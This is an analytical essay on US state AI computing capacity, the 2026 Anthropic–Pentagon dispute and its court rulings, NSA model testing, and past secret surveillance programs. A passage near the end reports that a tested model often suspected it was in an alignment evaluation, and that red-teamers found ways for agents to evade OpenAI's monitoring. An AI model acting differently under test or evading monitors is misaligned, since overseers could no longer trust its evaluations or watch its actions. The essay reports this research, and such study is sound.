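The secret $9 billion request for spy agencies' chips was partly meant to pay for data centers that can power and cool Grace Blackwell chips. Congress had not yet approved the request as of May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing capacity sooner.

Amazon's plan comes to about $85,000 per chip, including buildings. At that price, $9 billion would buy roughly 106,000 chips and $800 million about 9,500. Both chip counts are probably too high, since secure buildings cost more and Amazon buys in bulk. Even so, the larger request would probably add substantially to what the agencies have, while the $800 million seems to have been more of a stopgap.

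Public records do not show whether Congress approved the $9 billion. The government discloses one total for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most of the spy agencies' work. The request for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 was $81.9 billion. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) rules out further disclosures, apart from some unclassified items. The chip money would be about 11 percent of that total if included, but it may not be, because officials published the total in April, a month before the chip request became known.

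The bills that the intelligence committees have approved are of little help in tracing this spending. The House committee passed one in July that made AI a priority, as Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The Senate committee followed in August, and its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026) puts the detailed amounts in a classified schedule. If the bill passes, that schedule will have the legal force of a public law, but while senators can read it under the committee's rules, the public can't. An authorization also only permits spending, so the agencies need a separate appropriation to get the money.

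Another possible route for AI funding was the White House's June request for $87.6 billion, made mainly because of the war with Iran. Its closest item to AI funding was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no breakdown, according to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military and wants Congress to fund such software, but the figures don't depend on his argument.

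The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Amazon and other providers would need a long time to build classified data centers for the new chips. So even if Congress did approve the money in the second half of 2026, the agencies may still be waiting for most of the machines.

### The Pentagon's plan to own its machines

A different Pentagon request comes closest to a state-owned alternative to the commercial clouds. For fiscal 2027 the department asked for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The department wants to replace scattered groups of chips with AI supercomputers in secure data centers at several sites. An official described this as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" and expected it to serve other departments too. At Amazon's cost per chip, the money would buy about 350,000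 chips, more than half the number in Amazon's whole government expansion.

The same budget includes a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", a program that had no funding in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The two requests may overlap, so adding them together could count some of the money twice.

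The administration wanted to pay for the $4.2 billion line, and at least part of the Arsenal, through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority, outside the yearly spending bills. It was counting on about $350 billion for defense from such a bill. House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", the trade publication MeriTalk reported, and senior Republicans in the Senate doubted that the bill would pass. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that his department would have to make trade-offs without the money, MeriTalk reported.

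Senate appropriators saved some of the programs by moving nearly $69 billion into their regular spending bill. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, about $56 billion of this is for munitions contracts, missile defense and F-35 fighter jets, which leaves around $13 billion for everything else, less than half of what the Arsenal would cost. The Senate bill might pay for a first stage, but the money moved into it could not cover the whole project.

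Delays in Congress would particularly harm a new program. When the yearly spending bills are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps last year's programs going but gives a program that had no money last year no funding to continue. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds that such resolutions do not extend reconciliation money either. It also records that the government had committed only half of an earlier reconciliation law's defense funds almost a year after the law passed.

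President Trump ordered a plan for computing across all the national security agencies in NSPM-11, his memorandum of June 5, 2026. He gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap. It was to ensure "adequate access to advanced computing resources" and to include new high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not require them to publish the roadmap, so they could have finished it without the public knowing. The memorandum also makes the facilities subject to appropriations, so the roadmap alone could not fund them.

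### A commercial cloud inside secure buildings

Companies can do much of the work even inside the government's most secure facilities, as a deal between CoreWeave and Leidos shows. CoreWeave rents AI chips to the biggest labs, and Leidos is a large government contractor. On July 30, 2026, they announced that CoreWeave would put its AI platform in facilities approved for the most sensitive intelligence, to serve the spy agencies and the Pentagon.

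Leidos will handle security approvals, secure design, cyber operations and the links to agencies' own systems, according to Constantin (2026) in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. A commercial cloud company can't easily do this work itself. Constantin thinks the constraint here is clearance, not the supply of chips. That seems right for CoreWeave, which already has chips, but the spy agencies' shortage in May shows that the government as a whole needed both clearance and chips.

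Both companies call the service "sovereign". The Pentagon uses that word for machines it wants to own, but here it describes a private company's platform with a contractor handling security. A sovereign AI system may be one that the state controls, or one that only keeps the state's data away from outsiders. If CoreWeave and its customers fall out, an agency that does not own the machines might have to move its work elsewhere.

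### Data centers on Army land

A data center on a military base may be privately owned and do no secret work. In November 2026 the Army offered private developers land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. The leases would run for 25 years and could be extended (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

The Army mostly seems to want electricity. It will consider a power plant alone, or a power plant with a data center, but not a data center alone. Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). The Army's notice describes the data centers as commercial (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Their owners could rent them to a bank or a video service.

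Such a site might later have advantages for classified work, such as fences, guards and its own power, but the building would still have to meet the rules for classified networks. It would be a mistake to count these sites as secret state compute until a developer agrees to meet those rules.

Nothing has been built under the November offer, because proposals are not due until January 18, 2027. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army had already received 200 proposals after an earlier call for ideas, which also covered manufacturing and other projects. The Pentagon already had some data center leases under way by July, according to a Politico report relayed in Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026). Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that House members were uneasy enough to add language to the defense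 spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers on bases.

### What exists so far

By December 2026, the clearest evidence of working machines was still for older systems: Amazon's existing classified clouds, Microsoft's sealed cloud for the spy agencies, and Venado at Los Alamos. The newer projects were mostly announcements and requests. Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 but gave no completion date, and its progress is unclear. As of September, Congress had not passed the yearly defense authorization bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

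Adding up the headline sums would therefore badly overstate the spending. Amazon's $50 billion, the Pentagon's $29.5 billion and the spy agencies' $9 billion come to almost $90 billion, but Amazon's figure is a ceiling and the other two are requests. Some of the money could also be counted twice, since the agencies may spend part of theirs renting what Amazon builds.

### Training on secret data

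All these machines could run trained models. The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train models on classified data, which would change the kind of computing the government holds as well as the amount.

Most current systems avoid such training by looking information up. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a library that contains only documents the analyst is allowed to see. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The system can then delete the exchange, and the model's weights stay the same. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes several small companies whose business is building these libraries and the software around them.

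Training puts information into a model's weights. A model trained on years of intercepted messages might learn codes, slang and patterns of behavior that a search that returns a few documents would miss. But it could also reveal information to users who aren't cleared to see it. An agency could avoid this by training a separate model for each group of cleared users, but that would take more chips and lose some of the benefit of combining the data.

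Training a model on secrets would also affect who controls it. The trained version would presumably have to stay on classified machines, so the lab could not sell it or use it freely in its own work. This would bring the government closer to exclusive access, because no commercial customer could get that version. The government would still depend on the lab, because when the lab produced a better model, the agency would need the new weights and would have to repeat the training.

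German mentions only that a report of these discussions drew immediate criticism. A Pentagon official told him that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but would not give a timeline or technical details. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon has considered the idea, and it does not show that any company has started.

### Rival or customer

The four kinds of control are spread unevenly across the projects. Few of the contracts are public, so some entries in the table are inferences from how such arrangements normally work.

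| Project | Who owns the machines | Who runs them | Who holds the weights | Who sets the terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's expansion | Amazon | Amazon | Model makers, with copies on Amazon's machines | Agencies, Amazon and model makers, by contract |
| Chips for spy agencies ($9 billion) | Unclear, probably cloud companies in many cases | Mainly Amazon, if it goes into existing clouds | Model makers, with copies on the classified clouds | Agencies and suppliers, by contract |
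| CoreWeave and Leidos | Unclear | CoreWeave and Leidos share the work | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pentagon's AI Arsenal | The government | Unclear, possibly contractors | Probably model makers, with copies for the government | The Pentagon and its suppliers |
| Data centers on Army land | Private developers, while the Army keeps the land | Developers or their tenants | Whoever uses the site | Whoever uses the site, under the lease |

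The AI Arsenal is the only one of the five that would clearly give the government its own machines, and Congress may not fund it. As Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the national security agencies' work for now "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own", with models that the labs built.

That makes the government a customer of the industry, though a very large one. A customer can still have power over its suppliers, particularly if it can switch between them. But switching labs does not help an agency much if both labs' models run on the same overloaded cloud.

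Government-owned machines would improve the Pentagon's position without making it a rival to the labs. With 350,000 chips, it would probably have enough hardware to train a strong model, depending on how many it could use together. It would still need researchers, data and the know-how that the labs have built up. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI themselves, but only where security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. The Pentagon's in-house chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, likewise ran commercial models in April 2026, and it handled only unclassified work. More than a million people have used it.

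Private ownership of the machines gives the public only weak protection, though a company's staff could notice if an agency used them illegally. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all declined to discuss the chip shortage with reporters because the work was classified. Cleared employees who saw something wrong would face legal limits on whom they could tell, and most would see only that the machines were busy. A rack of chips draws power in much the same way whether it is translating a foreign general's calls or sorting Americans by their political views. Spending records can show that the government is renting more machines, but an overseer would need the logs to find out what it is doing with them.

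## The disputes of 2026: who had power over whom

The government gets its AI models from private labs, so a lab that rejects the government's terms might be able to leave it without AI it relies on. Anthropic rejected the government's terms in 2026, and its dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence so far of how much power a lab and the government have over each other.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

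The Pentagon and Anthropic worked together without much trouble until late 2025. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations.

That fall the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. It wanted a clause permitting "any lawful use", which lets the government use a model for anything it considers legal. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets by itself.

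Amodei's reasons were partly practical, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that, if used for mass surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

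The Pentagon worried about depending on a company that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits, but that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the executive's question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use, and Michael cited nothing the company had done to stop it.

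On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the wording. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country's defense needs, to get Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the August ruling, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is essential.

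### The designation

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, which provides cloud services to both the military and Anthropic.

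Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Losing its Pentagon agreement, worth at most $100 million a year on average, was a small part of that threat. The government's economic power over Anthropic came mainly from the many other companies that sell to the government and cannot afford to lose it as a customer.

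### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a company must challenge each in a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. The courts have made four main rulings:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under one law, Section 3252 |
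| April 8 | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law, passed in 2018, while the case continued |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the relief permanent |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. The government first claimed that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed model, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly "poison" a future version. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings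 are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of them, which the First Amendment protects. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product in a way that denies or disrupts its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that Claude had refused government users more than once. It held that this was enough under the law, regardless of the company's good intentions.

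They also answered Anthropic's argument that it had no "kill switch". They replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The same point weakens the counterweight argument, because a copy of a model's weights protects the government from a lab only until the copy is out of date.

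Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as a defense against deceptive and subversive acts, so she thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits in its contract. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

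The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The group has an obvious interest in contractors' freedom to set terms, but its worry seems justified because all the major labs train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could fit any of them. The law requires the defense secretary to find that no less drastic measure is reasonably available. That requirement may not restrain a future secretary much, because the majority let Hegseth meet it without examining Claude's uses one by one.

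Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier of vital military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it, because this makes operations uncertain. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for barring unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do.

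The two courts disagree less about the law than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower Section 3252. They do disagree about why the government acted. Lin attributed the measures to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed them to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Lin's explanation fits the angry posts in which Trump and Hegseth announced the measures. It also explains why the Pentagon, after two years of working under two limits, suddenly treated them as a security threat. The majority's explanation fits the timing, since the demand for the new clause came before the public argument. Officials may well have had both motives.

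The D.C. Circuit and Lin also treated the government's haste differently. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires, saying the matter was urgent. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic got a chance to respond later, and Hegseth rejected its response in June. Lin found no urgency that could justify punishing the company before hearing from it.

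On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

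For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling stops it from telling those contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and stops the agencies she named from carrying out Trump's ban. Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost most of its military business, and the Pentagon has given up a model whose abilities Hegseth had called "exquisite".

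### Eight companies that said yes

Anthropic could have stopped the Pentagon from using AI in these ways only if other suppliers had also refused, and they did not. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. The terms cover "lawful operational use", according to FedScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that these companies accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had resisted.

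Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how freely the companies agreed. Some may have thought, as Hegseth did, that an elected government should decide how to use its tools. Others may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had this fear, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures against Anthropic would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers.

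These agreements weaken the idea that private labs protect the public from government misuse of AI. One lab's refusal changes who supplies the model, but it limits what the government can do only if that lab's model is much better than the others or if several labs refuse together. Having eight suppliers also makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one lab, since it can drop one and keep the rest. Competition between the labs therefore gives the government a counterweight to them, even if it owns no chips.

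### The NSA exception

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it would normally have had to give up Anthropic's models too, but it had no good alternative. The older chips on its classified clouds could run Mythos but not the newest versions of ChatGPT. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, therefore authorized the agency to keep using an advanced Anthropic model.

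The officials described a contract that was close to completion in May. It left out the phrase "any lawful use" and had a carve-out to keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House hoped to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies. So within three months of banning Anthropic over its limits, the government was preparing to accept a limit close to one of them.

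It is doubtful that the chip shortage gave Anthropic the power to impose its terms, a power that more secret state compute might have taken away. Officials said the spy agencies did not mind the limits, because the law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they can collect about Americans abroad. If they are right, the NSA gave up very little by accepting Anthropic's terms.

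That may also be too generous to the agencies. A contract and a statute can cover different things, and an agency's lawyers decide much of what the statute means in practice. An agency that reads the law narrowly might collect data that a contract would put off limits. The text of the contract is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the carve-out adds to existing law.

### Would more chips have weakened Anthropic?

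Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency values its work at 100 with Anthropic's model, 90 with a rival's newest model and 50 with an older model. If the agency's chips can run only Anthropic's model and the older one, losing Anthropic lowers that value by 50. If it gets chips that can also run the rival's model, losing Anthropic lowers the value by only 10, so the agency can reject almost any condition Anthropic sets without risking much.

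This works only if the rival will sell on better terms. If the rival insists on the same limits, an agency that won't accept them has to use the older model and loses 50, however many chips it has. In May the NSA had neither the chips nor a willing rival. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA, and officials hoped that a contract with Anthropic would help them get one with OpenAI.

More chips can also make an agency depend more on the labs. If they let it hand twice as much work to AI, all the values double, and the agency loses 20 instead of 10 if Anthropic refuses. That is still less than 50, but the agency would lose more than before if every lab refused at once. An agency that has replaced analysts with AI could also find it hard to hire them back.

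More compute of the right kind would probably have made it easier for the NSA to replace Anthropic, but it would not have given the agency a model if no lab had been willing to supply one. It would help most when a single company refuses, and the Pentagon had already dealt with one such refusal by finding other suppliers.

The Pentagon's position in February is a better test of what compute can do. Its classified systems already held copies of Claude, and Anthropic could not see how anyone used them, so the Pentagon could in practice have ignored the company's limits. It still wanted Anthropic's permission, perhaps partly because contractors such as Palantir had also agreed to Anthropic's terms and could have faced legal trouble for breaking them. Officials also needed future models and worried that Anthropic might train refusals into them, and operational control of the current system did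 not solve either problem.

### The June 2 order

In June the administration turned to a different source of power, which was early access to models that the labs had not yet released. Trump had planned to sign an order on this in May, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand because he "didn't like aspects of it". He signed an order on June 2. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it works like this:

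1. Within 60 days, a group of agencies led by the NSA develops a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how good an AI model is at cyber operations.
2. The agencies set a threshold. A model that passes it can become a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting three other senior officials.
3. A lab can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.
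4. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory license. Ropes & Gray still expects that labs that stay out could face informal pressure, particularly once their competitors have joined. The secret threshold adds to this pressure because a lab may not know in advance whether its model will pass it. The public also cannot comment on the tests, though it usually can when an agency sets a standard.

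The NSA is a sensible choice for testing cyber abilities, since few organizations know more about breaking into computers. But its job includes breaking into foreign networks, so it may want to use a model that it is supposed to be assessing for danger. It could also have reasons to keep quiet about a weakness that the model finds in widely used software. A civilian standards agency would have less of a conflict of interest, though it would not have as much expertise.

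Thirty days of early access is also a mild form of exclusive access, since the government and the lab might be the only ones with the strongest model for up to a month. With today's systems, that is probably too short to help anyone much in seizing power. It could matter more if AI progress speeds up or the government starts asking for longer.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as part of a turn away from Trump's earlier hands-off approach. Klare links the change to Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed officials, and to the dispute over Anthropic's limits. NSPM-11 followed later that week and included a ban on suppliers shutting off AI systems that the government uses.

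### Export controls and a request

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licenses, the administration showed that it could still take a model off the market. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

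The Lawfare analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of what the government can do, though two episodes don't yet make a system with known rules. A licensing law would specify what a lab had to prove and where it could appeal, but a government request comes with no such procedure. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may also find it hard to decline one.

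Caution may have been justified, because models that find software flaws as well as Mythos does could help criminals and hostile states, and a government that could never delay a release would have little protection against a reckless lab. But the power to delay releases could also be used against a lab that had annoyed the president. Lin found that officials had misused another national security power in this way a few months earlier.

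### Law and money did most of the work

The government used its importance as a buyer, and laws that Congress had passed for other purposes, to designate Anthropic, threaten its customers and make it withdraw two models. It needed no chips or classified data centers to do this. This is a problem for the counterweight claim, because it suggests that the United States already had strong power over its labs without much compute of its own.

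But law and money can't do everything that compute can. Ordering a company to withdraw a model doesn't show officials whether the model is safe, and the Commerce Department cannot judge when to lift the order without someone able to test it. A law also can't help the NSA read intercepted messages if the only lab with a suitable model stops working with the agency. Compute is useful for testing models and keeping services running, but law is better at making a company stop doing something.

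Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He did not carry out the threat, so no court ruled on whether the act allows this. He switched to the designation instead. An early analysis in Lawfare predicted that the designation would face serious legal problems, though it conceded that Claude raised some concerns about reliability. The designation did run into such problems in California, but so far it has not in Washington.

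The executive's speed is the most worrying sign of authoritarian risk. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against a domestic critic in a single afternoon, before officials had written the memo that was supposed to justify them. Lin blocked most of the measures 27 days later. But the D.C. Circuit left the designation under the 2018 law in place throughout, and in April it weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss for one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company in these public disputes was rich, knew what the government had done to it and could sue, whereas someone harmed by a secret AI program might never find out.

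### Secret tests and published ones

Testing is probably the most useful way for secret state compute to check the labs. The NSA can try a model against real classified systems, which no outside group could do. It can also learn whether a lab has understated a danger. The spy agencies' $9 billion chip request suggests that money will not be the main obstacle, although the amounts for the NSA and for testing are not public.

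It is hard to tell how well the NSA's testing works. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta reported. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public learned of the best-known result, on how well Mythos could attack classified systems, from a senator and an anonymous official, whose accounts conflicted.

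Some secrecy is necessary, because a report explaining how a model broke into a classified network would help others do the same. But the names of the participating labs, the number of models tested and whether any failed would do little to help an attacker. Without that information, the public cannot tell a program that stops dangerous releases from one that approves everything.

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government body can get early access to models and still publish what it finds. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee. It also tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. This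 is a problem for Anthropic, the institute and anyone else who relies on such tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, has published even more direct criticism. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misbehavior posed a low risk of catastrophe. It agreed, but called the company's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

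These published tests have weaknesses that the NSA's may not. METR needs a lab's permission to look inside, and a lab that expects a bad review can refuse. METR also cannot test a model on classified networks, and its public reports leave out some evidence. The NSA's program is voluntary too, but the government awards contracts and sets export controls, so a lab has more to lose by refusing.

METR and the UK institute have a different kind of influence because they publish their findings. Customers, journalists, legislators and rival labs can read a finding and put pressure on the company, and other researchers can dispute it. When the NSA finds a serious flaw, the lab may fix it, but it may also persuade officials that the flaw doesn't matter, or the NSA may decide the flaw is worth keeping. With nothing published, the public couldn't tell which of these had happened.

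## Historical cases of secret state power

Outsiders can usually judge the oversight of a secret program only years later, after files and testimony come out. Enough has come out about five American surveillance programs to show who knew about them and what those people did. Two public projects that competed with private companies, one in electricity and one in genetics, are better evidence on whether government computing could act as a check on private labs.

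### Five programs and how long they stayed secret

The public knows about the three oldest programs largely because of the Church Committee, a Senate committee that Frank Church led in 1975 and 1976.

- In SHAMROCK, telegraph companies gave the Army, and later the NSA, copies of international telegrams.
- In COINTELPRO, the FBI secretly tried to disrupt political groups, including communists, the Ku Klux Klan, and civil rights and antiwar organizations.
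- In MINARET, the NSA picked out the international messages of Americans whose names other agencies had put on watch lists.
- After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some communications into and out of the country without a court order.
- The NSA also collected records of which phone numbers called each other, and when, for a large share of American calls.

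| Program | Began | Became public | Delay | Who exposed it | Overseers who already knew | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | July 1975 | 30 years | Reporters, then the Church Committee | President Truman, some cabinet members, and two committee chairmen in 1948 | It had ended in May 1975. A 1978 law set rules for such surveillance |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | March 1971 | 15 years | Burglars who took FBI files | Some attorneys general, White House advisers and House members, in outline | The FBI ended it in 1971. The attorney general issued guidelines in 1976 |
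| MINARET and earlier watch lists | Early 1960s | October 1975 | About 14 years | The Church Committee | Two attorneys general and two defense secretaries, in general terms | The NSA had stopped in 1973. The 1978 law followed |
| Warrantless interception | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years | The New York Times | A few members of Congress and one judge at a time | It moved under court orders in 2007. Congress authorized much of it in 2008 |
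| Phone records | October 2001 | June 2013 | Almost 12 years | Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, through The Guardian | The intelligence committees and, from 2006, the surveillance court | Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection in 2015 |

The same secret presidential orders authorized both the phone program and the warrantless interception. The ACLU's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) lists telephone metadata (records of calls without the content) among what those orders covered. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA had a huge database of call records, but the government did not confirm it until Snowden leaked a court order in 2013.

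The median delay is about 14 years, longer than three presidential terms. Even the shortest delay was long enough to matter in an election. The Times held its story for at least a year at the White House's request, and Bush won re-election in 2004 while the program was still secret.

These figures are biased because they leave out every program that is still secret. If some of those have been running for 40 years, the true median is higher. A second bias runs in the other direction, because when an agency's lawyer or a committee stops a bad idea early, the episode may stay classified. The known cases therefore probably make overseers look worse than they are. Nobody outside government can say which bias is larger.

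### What the overseers did with what they knew

The FBI approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and falsely labeled members of violent groups as informers. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) found that some officials outside the FBI had received notice of two of the program's five parts, those against communists and white racist groups. The notices left out the most harmful methods, and there is no record that anyone asked for more detail. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another said he could not have stopped it.

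Some officials preferred not to know about secret programs. In one case, the CIA was illegally opening mail. When it wanted to tell Postmaster General J. Edward Day this secret, he replied that he "would rather not know anything about it", according to the Church Committee.

Officials who investigated often depended on the agency under investigation for their information. The Justice Department did not look into COINTELPRO until 1974, three years after the burglary that exposed it, and its reviewers agreed to read the FBI's summaries instead of the files. One summary described an anonymous letter to a Chicago gang leader as a way to "drive a wedge" between his group and the Black Panthers. The original document said that the gang was prone to shooting, the letter would tell him there was a "hit" out for him, and reprisals might follow. An inspector who reads only an agency's summary of its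 AI logs could be misled in the same way.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in February 1976 that the attorney general had denied it proper access to FBI investigative files, despite its clear legal authority to examine the bureau's work.

The White House more tightly restricted who knew about the surveillance that began in 2001. The 1978 law was supposed to be the only basis for foreign intelligence wiretapping inside the United States, but John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that it could not restrict the president in this way. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), colleagues in the department normally check such opinions. For the program's first year and a half, however, Yoo was the only person in his office who knew about it. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned from the press that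 Yoo had worked on it.

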